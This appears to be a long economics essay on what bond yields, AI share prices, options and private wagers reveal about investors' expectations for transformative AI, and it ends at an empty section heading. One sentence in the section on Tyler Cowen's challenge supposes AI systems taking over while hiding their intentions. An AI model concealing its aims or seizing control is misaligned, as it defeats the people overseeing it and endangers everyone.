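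Nvidia's history supports the claim about timing. One investor who had recommended watching semiconductor shares reported in a comment to Chow and colleagues that Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year. Traders are also better equipped to forecast chip sales than economic growth in the 2040s, because they get feedback on sales every quarter and those who forecast well attract more money.

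Shulman also argued that investors who believe in AGI could not yet push AI share prices as high as they thought justified. By Shulman's estimate at the time, those investors had less than $1 trillion between them, and a larger group of sceptics would sell to them as prices rose. Chow and colleagues answered that a price can change without much trading, and that the best-informed traders have the most to gain from correcting a wrong one.

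The reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody can profit from a short timeline, but it is less useful for inferring from share prices when AI will arrive. If rising sales are enough to make shareholders rich, the price can be high because investors expect those sales, even if they haven't considered what happens afterwards.

### What current valuations require

A rough calculation for Nvidia shows how much growth is needed to justify a high share price. In August 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, according to Roytburg. That implies annualized revenue of about $186 billion in mid-2025, and a market value of $4 trillion was more than 21 times that.

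Suppose shareholders want a return of 10% a year, Nvidia keeps half its revenue as profit, and its shares will sell for 20 times profit in five years. Ignoring dividends, revenue would have to grow by 28% a year to reach about $640 billion. After the doubling in the first year, growth of about 14% a year would be enough. A higher starting share price would raise the revenue target in proportion. Revenue of $640 billion would be remarkable for one company, but it equals only about 2% of current US output.

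In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI must have become for the capital spending of five Nvidia customers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) to break even. That spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts imply about $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

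They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so spending $155 billion a year would maintain a stock worth $620 billion. If productivity is multiplied by *x*, the companies will want *x* times as much equipment. Over four years, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock, build the extra equipment, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock three times. Setting the cost of all this equal to total spending for 2024–2027 gives

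620 × (1.75*x* − 0.75) = 2,452

so *x* is about 2.7. Because AI began as only about 3% of the economy, a gain of this size adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

Wachter and Wachter get much faster growth by allowing for further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Chance | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Average per year |
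|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 8.3 points |

They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the spending data directly support only the first row. Even in the last row, which they call the singularity scenario, growth is far below 30% a year.

The spending also reflects managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom could be a bubble, or a race in which each company invests as if it will win. But a race alone doesn't explain the spending, because the required gain still ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle when they repeat the calculation assuming each company expects to be the sole survivor.

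For the years after 2030, the paper uses share prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500 index of large American companies cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. Adding 5% for risk to a real interest rate of 2.7% gives a required return of nearly 8%. To justify that price, dividends must therefore grow by about 7% a year indefinitely, which would require about a 4% chance each year that AI causes another 2.7-fold jump.

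This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If investors demand a risk premium of only three percentage points, the required growth falls to 4.6% and the yearly chance of a jump to 2.7%. Share buybacks also raise dividends per share, even when total profits don't grow. The 7% applies to the whole index, including companies like Walmart, while the jumps raise productivity only in the AI sector.

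### Paying for insurance

Some of the premium on AI shares may come from investors who want insurance against losing their wages to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who expect this loss. They would like to own part of whatever replaces them, but founders and early backers hold much of it privately, and some of the companies don't exist yet. Public AI shares are the best insurance available, so investors bid them up.

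In the model, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25% poorer. Chen assumes that people are quite averse to risk (*σ* is 4), so a dollar becomes about three times as valuable to them after a singularity. AI shares initially pay 15% of all dividends. After a singularity they pay 32% of a larger total, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. The table gives the resulting prices as multiples of dividends.

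| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio | Ratio if 20% of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to double the valuation of AI shares relative to others, yet it puts the median date about 69 years away. Chen's inputs imply that AI shares return about 7.3% a year on average in this case, compared with 9.9% for other shares, so the high price isn't a sign of high expected returns either. Investors knowingly accept the lower return because AI shares act as insurance against the singularity. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap, because investors can't benefit from the insurance if they die.

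The model is good evidence that hedging could matter, but weaker evidence that it does. If there is no chance of a singularity, the model values all shares at about 9.5 times dividends, a tenth of the S&P 500's actual multiple. It also assumes that a household that depends heavily on wages sets share prices, but the wealthy have the most influence on them. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but higher earnings explain some of that difference.

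AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen reports an error in one result, about when households would block AI development, but the error doesn't affect the valuations.

### The Citrini episode

A work of fiction provided a rough test of how investors react to fears about AI. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay co-written with Alap Shah and narrated from June 2028. In the story, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond by automating more. The S&P 500 falls to 38% below its 2026 high, according to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026).

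The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% (City AM, *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*). Many companies named in the essay fell further. DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone fell at least 6%, and Visa, Mastercard and Uber fell at least 4% (The Edge Singapore). The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9% (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*).

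Investors were also worrying about trade policy and new AI tools that day, so the fall in the indexes is weak evidence that the essay moved prices. The losses among delivery, payment and private-credit companies are stronger evidence, because these businesses have little in common apart from being in the essay. But news reports tend to pick out the shares that fell most. A proper test would compare every company in the essay with similar companies it doesn't mention.

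In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin took the episode as a remarkable sign that investors in financial markets look far ahead. The typical dollar of a share's value comes from payments 10 or 20 years away, so a story about 2028 matters to the share's price today. But it is at least as plausible that the episode shows the opposite, because the essay called itself a "scenario, not a prediction" and contained no secret information, so efficient prices should already have reflected the possibility it described. Perhaps many investors had not thought about it, or perhaps they sold because they expected others to sell.

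Critics also disputed the essay's economics. Halperin was not convinced that spending would collapse, since whoever receives the income from AI has to do something with it. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that blamed ignorance of macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

Whatever the cause, the shares fell on a story in which AI succeeds quickly, so a falling stock market is compatible with investors expecting AI sooner. The episode also doesn't support the hedging theory. If technology shares insure people against losing their jobs to AI, they should hold up when that fear grows, but the Nasdaq fell 1.1%, slightly more than the S&P 500. However, the Nasdaq is a poor stand-in for AI shares because it includes software companies that AI might replace.

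### Whether options can isolate extreme outcomes

A share price averages over every possible future, including those in which an option pays nothing. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, by a certain date. Suppose a share costs $200 today, and a trader buys a two-year call with a strike of $600 and sells one with a strike of $610. The pair pays $10 if the share ends above $610 and nothing if it ends below $600. If the pair costs 30 cents, the risk-neutral probability that the share will at least triple is about 3%, ignoring interest. Wang and Chen trace this use of options to 1978 work by Breeden and Litzenberger.

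As with event contracts, the 3% has to be adjusted for how much investors would value an extra dollar in that outcome before it reflects their actual belief. If they would be four times as rich when the share price tripled, the 3% corresponds to a belief of 11%. If AI would instead make them poorer, so that a dollar was worth three times as much to them, it corresponds to 1%.

An extreme rise in share prices doesn't always accompany an extreme change in the economy. Nvidia has more than doubled within a year while the economy grew at its usual pace, and a transformation whose profits went to private laboratories or governments might not triple any public share. Options on a broad index are a better measure of transformation, since few ordinary events would triple the value of all large companies. But no option pays after extinction, and exchange-traded options on single American shares rarely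 last longer than about three years. Option prices can indicate how likely investors think a huge rise in a particular share is over the next few years, but not whether transformative AI or an ordinary boom would cause it, or what investors expect by 2035.

### Whether shares and bonds contradict each other

The simplest explanation for high share prices alongside moderate bond yields is that a few companies could become very profitable while the economy grows only slightly faster. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further jumps, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. With *σ* at 1, that would raise real interest rates by about 0.8 percentage points, which is less than they have risen since the end of 2022.

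Uncertainty can hold yields down even if investors expect much faster growth. Wachter and Wachter calculate returns for an AI-dominated economy in which further jumps are possible. Because people can't be sure the jumps will come, they save more than the Ramsey rule alone implies. With risk aversion of 3, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand on shares rises by about three points. Wachter and Wachter add that safer government debt could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields. But with risk aversion of 1, the safe rate rises by about two points, so this explanation for low yields depends on investors being cautious.

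This part of the paper also doesn't explain why shares are expensive, because faster growth and higher required returns cancel out exactly, leaving the value of the whole market at 49.5 times consumption with or without AI. To infer 7% growth from the S&P 500, Wachter and Wachter had to hold the required return fixed by assuming that global investors supply capital at a set price.

Hedging explains the prices of both bonds and AI shares, because people who fear losing their wages want to own both. Under Chen's assumptions, raising the yearly chance of a singularity from zero to 1% lowers the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points and makes AI shares far more expensive. The rate would fall unless more than about two-thirds of singularities caused extinction. The size of the effect is doubtful because the model's interest rates start above 10%.

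Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that optimism about AI shares raises interest rates while companies are building, and that the savings of the wealthy later lower them. This timing may matter too, because a thirty-year yield averages over both periods. Even excessive optimism can have a lasting effect, since the data centres remain after share prices fall.

Share prices and bond prices would be inconsistent if AI valuations made sense only with explosive economic growth soon, and if ordinary bondholders expected to share in that growth. Neither condition was needed to justify Nvidia's valuation in late 2025. Its shareholders may be counting on little more than several years of strong chip sales, so someone who expects growth of 30% a year within a decade can't cite Nvidia's share price as evidence that investors agree.

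## When a forecast commits its holder to a trade

A short timeline commits someone to a trade only if a traded price depends on the event they predict, the price will move while the gains are still useful to them, and they can hold the position until then. Many short timelines don't meet all three conditions. People who agree about the date can therefore reasonably hold very different investments, and some have no reason to trade.

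### Whether any price depends on the event

The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but no bond or share pays out when a company reaches that milestone. To trade bonds on this forecast, a forecaster also needs a belief about how soon automated research would speed up growth or cause a disaster. To trade shares, they need a belief about who would keep the profits.

Depending on these further beliefs, forecasts of very powerful AI can support opposite trades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, told investors in November 2026 that full-on superintelligence would arrive in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*). He expects most of today's companies to lose their value on the way, which is a reason to sell most shares. But Yglesias (2026), in *The economy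 could survive a downtick in A.I*, mentions people worried about AI safety who recommend large bets that the whole stock market will rise steeply.

### What a dollar will be worth after the event

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if AGI arrives. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance expects the contract to pay 60 cents on average, but whether they should buy it depends on how much they would value a dollar after AGI arrives. The formula for risk-neutral probability gives the most they should pay.

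| Value of a dollar if AGI arrives, relative to its value if not | Most this person should pay |
|---|---|
| One-fifth, because everyone is rich | 23 cents |
| The same | 60 cents |
| Twice, because their wages have gone | 75 cents |

The person who expects to be rich if AGI arrives should not buy Yes at 30 cents, even though they think AGI is twice as likely as the price suggests. They should consider buying No. If No costs 70 cents, they would lose money on average, getting back 40 cents for every 70 they spent. But No is worth up to 77 cents to them because it pays out if AGI doesn't arrive, when they would still need the money.

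Someone who doesn't know whether AGI would make them rich or take away their wages should pay about 60 cents or slightly more. If the two outcomes are equally likely once AGI arrives, a dollar is worth on average 1.1 times what it would be worth without AGI, and the most they should pay is 62 cents. The fear of losing a job therefore slightly outweighs an equal hope of getting rich.

These limits apply to a small first purchase and ignore fees and interest. They also depend on what else the person owns. An employee with valuable shares in an AI company will probably be rich if AGI arrives, so a contract that pays then is less useful to them than to a translator with the same timeline. If the translator buys the contract and the employee refuses, we can't conclude that the translator expects AGI sooner.

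### Whether the price will move in time

According to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, informed investors can't profit from transformative AI by betting on interest rates. The argument uses backward induction, or reasoning from the last day to the present. For example, patient investors would pay almost $100 now for a machine that will pay $100, plus compensation for the wait, on some unknown date.

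Now suppose the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives, when its owner will be either dead or so rich that the money makes no difference. Nobody will buy it on the last day before the payout, because it is useless to whoever owns it then. Nobody will buy it the day before that either, because they couldn't resell it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the price today is zero, even if everyone is certain that AI is coming.

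A bet on rising rates is different because it pays as soon as yields rise, which could be years before AI arrives. But believers can't push yields up by spending more themselves, because the world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion and people save a quarter to a third of world output every year. According to the argument, perhaps tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save. So a bet on rising rates is a bet that ordinary savers will realise AI is close early enough for the trader to enjoy the profits, and that they will respond by saving less. They might save more instead if they expect to lose their jobs.

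This describes well what the bet requires, but it doesn't follow that nobody should make it. The induction fails if a trader has a reasonable chance of closing the position in time to use the profits. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives and, independently, a 20% chance that savers catch on and yields jump. Savers then catch on first about two-thirds of the time. The chance that they do so and the trader gets at least two years to spend the profits is about 55%. If savers have only a 2% chance of catching on each year, this combined chance falls to about 14%.

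The disagreement is therefore about how much warning savers will get. If AI first replaces many workers and visibly speeds up growth, people will have several years to change their plans, and yields can rise early. If it goes from research tool to catastrophe in a week, they won't have time to. Yields can also rise early without savers noticing anything, for example because of heavy borrowing to build data centres.

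A commenter on the 2023 post by Chow and colleagues suggested that belief in AGI might spread to everyone open to the idea and then stall for years, because the rest of the public remains sceptical. Yields would stop rising, and the last traders to join would be stuck with a position that no longer gained. Traders who foresee this will hesitate to join late, which makes joining early less attractive too. This could delay a correction, but the objection is weaker when AI keeps visibly improving, because sceptics keep getting new reasons to change their minds.

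### Borrowing as a bet

People who borrow money and spend it can gain from their forecast even if other investors never share it. With a 50% chance of extinction before repayment, a $10 interest-free loan costs them $5 in expectation, whether or not yields rise. They benefit even if a takeover is sudden, because they have already spent the money.

The highest interest rate worth paying on a loan depends on the forecast. Someone whose median date for extinction is ten years away sees about a 7% chance of it each year. At a real rate of 7%, their expected repayment is about the same as the amount borrowed, so they should probably take a loan at a lower rate if they can get one. For someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction over the decade, the risk lowers the expected cost of a loan by only about one percentage point a year, which is rarely enough to justify borrowing.

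In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) remarks that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but less fair to people who think it less likely. Most of them can't borrow at close to the government's rate, and they have to plan for the case in which they survive and owe the money. Debt is especially dangerous if AI takes the borrower's job and leaves everyone alive, because the borrower then has to make repayments when they have the least money.

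A fixed-rate mortgage is probably the safest form of the bet for an ordinary household. Like a short position in bonds, it gains value for the borrower if interest rates rise, but the lender can't demand more collateral if rates fall. The household still has to make the monthly payments. Carl Shulman, who defended AI shares as the better trade, has said that investors who expect transformative AI are attracted to cheap thirty-year mortgages. He had in mind people who want mild leverage for their investments, rather than money to spend before the world ends.

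Donors can use the same logic. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing to pay for AI safety work now, which they call "impatient philanthropy". This reverses the economist Phil Trammell's argument that donors who value future people as much as present ones should let their money grow while interest rates are positive. A donor who expects transformative AI within ten years has less time to use that growth. A foundation with an endowment can act on a short timeline without borrowing, by spending faster.

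### Holding on until the price moves

A trader who correctly predicts a price can still lose money if they have to close the position before the price gets there. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it and must eventually buy it back. If the price rises in the meantime, the broker demands more collateral (a margin call) and closes the position at a loss if the trader can't provide it.

Long-term bonds can move that far. At the end of 2022, the thirty-year real yield was 1.6%, a year after its low of −0.44%. If it had returned to that low, a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would have risen by about half. (A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point.) Someone who had sold short $100 of the fund would have owed about $150. A recession or a change in Federal Reserve policy could have caused that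 fall in yields without making transformative AI any less likely.

Professional traders also answer to other people. Many employees of the trading firm Jane Street reportedly read the forums where people debate AI timelines. But according to a comment on the 2023 post, nobody there makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money, and an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, bond prices may not reflect what well-informed people at trading firms think about AI.

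Running an independent fund doesn't solve the problem. Clients can't check a forecast for 2035, so they judge the manager by recent returns. A fund that loses 5% a year while it waits will be down about a quarter after six years, and many of its clients will have left by then.

However, these limits mostly affect traders who borrow. A pension fund or wealthy family that already owns long-term bonds can sell them and hold short-term ones instead, without margin calls or borrowing fees. Chow and colleagues mention this milder version of the trade. If many such investors expected transformative AI within ten years, their sales could move yields even if nobody sold short. Some institutions have to hold long-term bonds to match the pensions they owe, but many investors don't. Limits to arbitrage therefore explain a small or temporary error in yields better than a large one that lasts for years.

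### What the bond short earned

Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Treasury investors had $1 trillion at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, with an average duration of four years. If yields rose by three percentage points, about the effect of Cotra's timeline in the model, those bonds would lose 12% of their value, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left would account for 55% of that loss. Chow and colleagues assumed that only the yields on these longer bonds would rise, and rounded the result down to $1 trillion.

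That figure is the loss bondholders would suffer, not the profit available to traders. To collect all of it, people with short timelines would have to sell short every long-term Treasury in private hands at the old price, but their first sales would begin to lower that price. The estimate is useful as a measure of how large the mistake would be if investors were wrong, and even a tiny fraction of it would make a trader rich.

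Chow and colleagues proposed shorting LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years. A three-point rise in yields would cut its price by about 60%. They also listed funds that do the shorting for the buyer, including one with three times the exposure, which they calculated would return 162%. That figure is a rough guide at best, because such funds usually reset their borrowing daily, so their returns over several years can differ greatly from three times the market's move.

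Real yields did rise, but by much less than three points. The thirty-year yield rose 1.15 points between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Multiplying that rise by a duration of 20 gives the short seller a gain of roughly 23% before carrying costs. The true figure is closer to 20%, because this rule is less accurate for large moves. At the 2.97% yield from August's auction, the same rule gives about 27%.

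Carrying costs could take most of the $23. A short seller has to pay the bonds' lender whatever the bonds pay, including the adjustment for inflation. If that came to about 5% a year (a real yield of 2% plus inflation of 3%), it would cost roughly $16 on a $100 position over three and a quarter years, leaving about $7. A large trader would also earn interest on the cash from the sale, or about $13 at 4% a year. An amateur whose broker kept that interest would have earned only the $7 for three years of risk.

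The position made money, but mostly for traders with good terms. The profit doesn't confirm the theory behind the trade, since the fight against inflation or borrowing for data centres would also have made it profitable. Nobody can calculate what Paul Christiano's short position earned without its size and dates.

AI shares did much better. Nvidia's 161% gain took less than a year, and its shareholders didn't have to borrow anything or pay a lender while they waited. The comparison overstates the advantage of shares, because it picks the most famous winner after the fact and because a short position ties up less cash than its face value. But Shulman's preference for AI shares looks right for anyone who expected a boom. For someone who expects extinction, shares are a poor substitute for borrowing, since a rise in Nvidia's price depends on customers and profits, while the benefit of never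 having to repay a loan does not.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

The largest known attempt to trade on a short timeline ran into nearly every problem described above. Aschenbrenner used his widely read essay on AGI as the investment thesis for a hedge fund. The fund had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman's (2025) profile in *Fortune*. By June 2026, it had reached more than $20 billion, with gains of over 1,000% after fees since its launch less than two years earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*.

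The fund, run by an investor with one of the shortest timelines in finance, also made large bets against the companies that most people associate with AI progress. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed $13.68 billion of positions, including $8.46 billion of put options on the main AI chip companies, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares the options covered, and the options themselves would have cost far less.

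The fund's main bets were on memory-chip makers and data-centre companies, such as SK Hynix and CoreWeave. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own holds four dollars of shares, so a 25% fall in their price wipes out its capital.

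In late July 2026, investors grew worried about spending on AI infrastructure that had yet to produce clear returns, and some memory-chip stocks fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, so Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Rivals had worked out what the fund owned and sold the same shares short, betting that it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. The trading firm Citadel eventually bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below its market value.

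Roytburg puts the fund's capital at $45 billion before the crash and $10 billion after it. Aschenbrenner reported a 67% loss for the month, which would have left about $15 billion, so the $45 billion figure may date from an earlier peak or include something else. Someone who owned the same memory shares without borrowing would have lost about 30% and could have waited for a recovery.

Clients who joined early still made money. Dina reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year through September. Those returns imply that $100 invested at the start of the year had grown to about $539 by the end of June, then shrunk to $188.50 by the end of September. Someone who backed the same forecast with the same manager but put in $100 at the end of June had $35 left. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* points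 out that these figures don't include the fall in AI shares in October.

*13F-Filing* (Klotter, 2026) lists only nine positions in the fund's latest filing and gives a 92% loss of value in 2026. That can't be the fund's return if the investor letter is accurate. It is probably the fall in the value of the holdings in the filing, which shrank when Citadel bought the portfolio. Such filings also omit private companies, so they would have left out the fund's stake in Anthropic before the company's recent initial public offering. After the offering, about 70% of the portfolio was in public shares and 30% in private companies.

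Aschenbrenner has changed how the fund bets more than what it bets on. By September it was buying options linked to AI companies such as AMD and CoreWeave (International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026)). A buyer who pays for an option in full can lose that payment but never faces a margin call. The fund has also stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and begun looking for a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner still expects superintelligence in 2028. The forced sale in July is therefore poor evidence about whether that date is right, but it shows that a forecast for 2028 is little help to a trader who needs cash now.

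### Wagers paid in advance

Private bets can avoid depending on when market prices move, and they can avoid the problem of collecting after the end of the world. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects badly designed AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because the optimist pays first, the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe and has nothing to collect afterward.

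Caplan made a second bet on the same terms in 2026, when he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Each bet works like a loan that the pessimist doesn't have to repay after extinction. The last column of the table shows the chance of extinction at which the bet breaks even for a pessimist who could otherwise borrow at a real rate of 3%.

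| Pessimist | Length | Real interest rate | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 13 years | 5.5% | 27% |
| Colbourn | Under 4 years | At least 19% | About 44% |

Colbourn's bet is a much stronger claim because it requires a higher chance of extinction in less than a third of the time. Caplan considers it a better deal than the first one, but adds that doomers should find his defeat more foreseeable now, since AI has improved faster than most people expected in 2017.

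The bets are weaker evidence of the bettors' probabilities than they seem. Someone who normally pays 6% real interest would find Yudkowsky's terms attractive even if they saw no chance of extinction, because the implied rate is only 5.5%. A pessimist who can borrow cheaply should prefer a bank loan to Colbourn's terms, however pessimistic they are. The sums are also tiny. The bets are probably most useful as public commitments, since both sides, if they survive, will have to admit in 2030 who was wrong.

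The bets also depend on trust, because Caplan has to believe that a person who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay him. That becomes harder with larger sums, which helps explain why a market in such bets hasn't developed. In an earlier wager, Colbourn accepted €10,000 as a donation to PauseAI, a campaign group he supports. He promised €20,000 in return, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. The donation lets a pessimist put the money toward preventing the disaster instead of toward personal spending.

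Bets that pay out after the event are less suitable for transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, will win $5,000 from Caplan if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse (Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*). One of the conditions involves a fourfold rise in inflation-adjusted world output. If Karnofsky's own consumption rose as much, the $5,000 would be worth about as much to him as $1,250 would without the boom. If the outcome were bad enough, he might be unable to collect at all.

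### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who predict doom should in some way be short the market, and that their failure to do so suggests they don't fully believe the prediction. His latest version of the challenge, Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only after a steep fall in share prices. The rest of the portfolio can stay in shares. The trade requires no borrowing, and anyone who turns out to be wrong can regard it as insurance they didn't need.

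Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI boosts the economy enormously, with a smaller but serious chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Yglesias similarly argues that optimists and safety advocates both think AI will be extraordinarily powerful, so from an investor's viewpoint the opposite of the safety view is "it's all a bubble". But he finds it a little embarrassing for safety advocates that their view isn't more clearly distinguished from optimism.

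Chivers's objection is convincing against selling shares short, since a boom would ruin the seller, but weaker against a small purchase of puts. Suppose a one-year put costs 2 cents for each dollar it would pay in a crash, and that this is a fair price for protection against ordinary crashes. A believer who sees a 20% chance of an AI boom that rules out a crash that year would value this protection at 1.6 cents. The put is still worth buying if they see more than a 0.4% chance of a crash caused by AI that leaves them time to spend the money. If the 2-cent price is twice what ordinary protection is worth, as it might be when many investors want insurance against the same crash, the threshold rises to 1.2%.

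The trade therefore depends on the chance of a crash with survivors, which may be very different from the chance of doom. Cowen claims that many or perhaps most bad scenarios pass through periods of great worry when a holder could sell the puts. The fall in share prices after Citrini's essay gives this claim some support. But share prices could keep rising until the end if AI companies make enormous profits while the danger grows. A takeover in which AI systems hide their intentions would also give no warning.

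A 10% chance of extinction by the mid-2030s is about 1% a year. If markets crash beforehand in half of those cases, the yearly chance of such a crash is 0.5%, which is close enough to the threshold that buying puts and not buying them are both defensible. At a 50% chance of extinction, the same assumption gives more than 3% a year, and buying puts looks clearly worthwhile. Cowen's challenge is hardest to answer for people who are very pessimistic and expect a crash before extinction.

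Cowen gives believers no credit for the AI shares they own, because someone who is totally wrong about AI can still expect a normal return from holding shares. The blog Strange Loop Canon lists "we bought Nvidia" as one of two common replies to him; the other is that nobody can trade on such an unforeseeable event. Owning Nvidia is weak evidence that someone expects extinction, because a person who expected only strong chip sales would have bought the same shares. But Cowen's reason doesn't apply to the options that Yglesias's acquaintances recommend. Call options on a whole index with strike prices far above its current level expire worthless unless share prices soar, so their buyers lose everything they paid if AI turns out to be ordinary. Buying these options therefore meets Cowen's standard for a real bet, though the buyers are betting on a boom.

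## Whether disagreement comes from private information, error or a different question

When Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on the end of the world, each learned that someone who knew the arguments was willing to take the other side, yet neither called off the bet. This is surprising under economic theory. The reasons people keep disagreeing in such cases may also explain the gap between AI forecasters and bond prices.

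### Why lasting disagreement is surprising

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities (a common prior) and then see different evidence. He proved that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

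Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one-third. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

Agreement is harder to reach if neither person knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say two-thirds, so you can't tell from the number how much evidence is behind it. Both people should still revise, announce their new numbers and revise again. The theorem implies they would continue until they agreed.

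A bond yield is much less informative about beliefs than a stated probability, because it mixes many people's beliefs with their tastes and circumstances. But traders reveal something about their beliefs when they accept a trade. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) showed in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that what they reveal can be enough to prevent people from trading on private information at all.

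Their example involves two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if some event happens and pays him a dollar if it doesn't. The evidence can take five forms, and neither person can tell all of them apart. Ann and Ben agree beforehand on the probability of each combination of evidence and outcome, shown in the middle columns of the table.

| Evidence | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
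|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the evidence is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a two-thirds chance. Ben knows it is 2 or 3 and gives the event a one-third chance. If neither reasons any further, both will be willing to bet against each other.

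But Ann should ask when Ben would accept. If the evidence were 5, Ann would know it and refuse. So when Ben knows only that the evidence is 4 or 5, Ben can infer that Ann will accept only if it is 4. Ben would then have a 25% chance of winning, so Ben refuses in both cases. Ann can work this out, so if Ben accepts, Ann knows that the evidence is 3 and the odds are even. Ben can reason about Ann in the same way. Neither expects to gain from the bet, and if they dislike risk even slightly, they won't make it.

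The general theorem requires four things:

- The traders dislike risk, or are at least indifferent to it.
- They have already made every trade that would benefit both sides, so nobody needs to trade for insurance or cash.
- They agree on how to interpret evidence, meaning how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't.
- It is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone involved is willing to make it.

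The traders can start with different probabilities for the event itself. If they do, they will already have bet on that disagreement, and new private information gives them no reason to bet again.

The third condition probably fails for AI. A forecaster with a short timeline may see a model that writes its own training code as a step towards explosive growth, while a bond investor sees a useful software product. Watching the same demonstration could make them disagree more. The second condition fails too, since a translator worried about losing work may want to hold bonds or AI shares whatever they think the probabilities are.

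### Why people go on disagreeing

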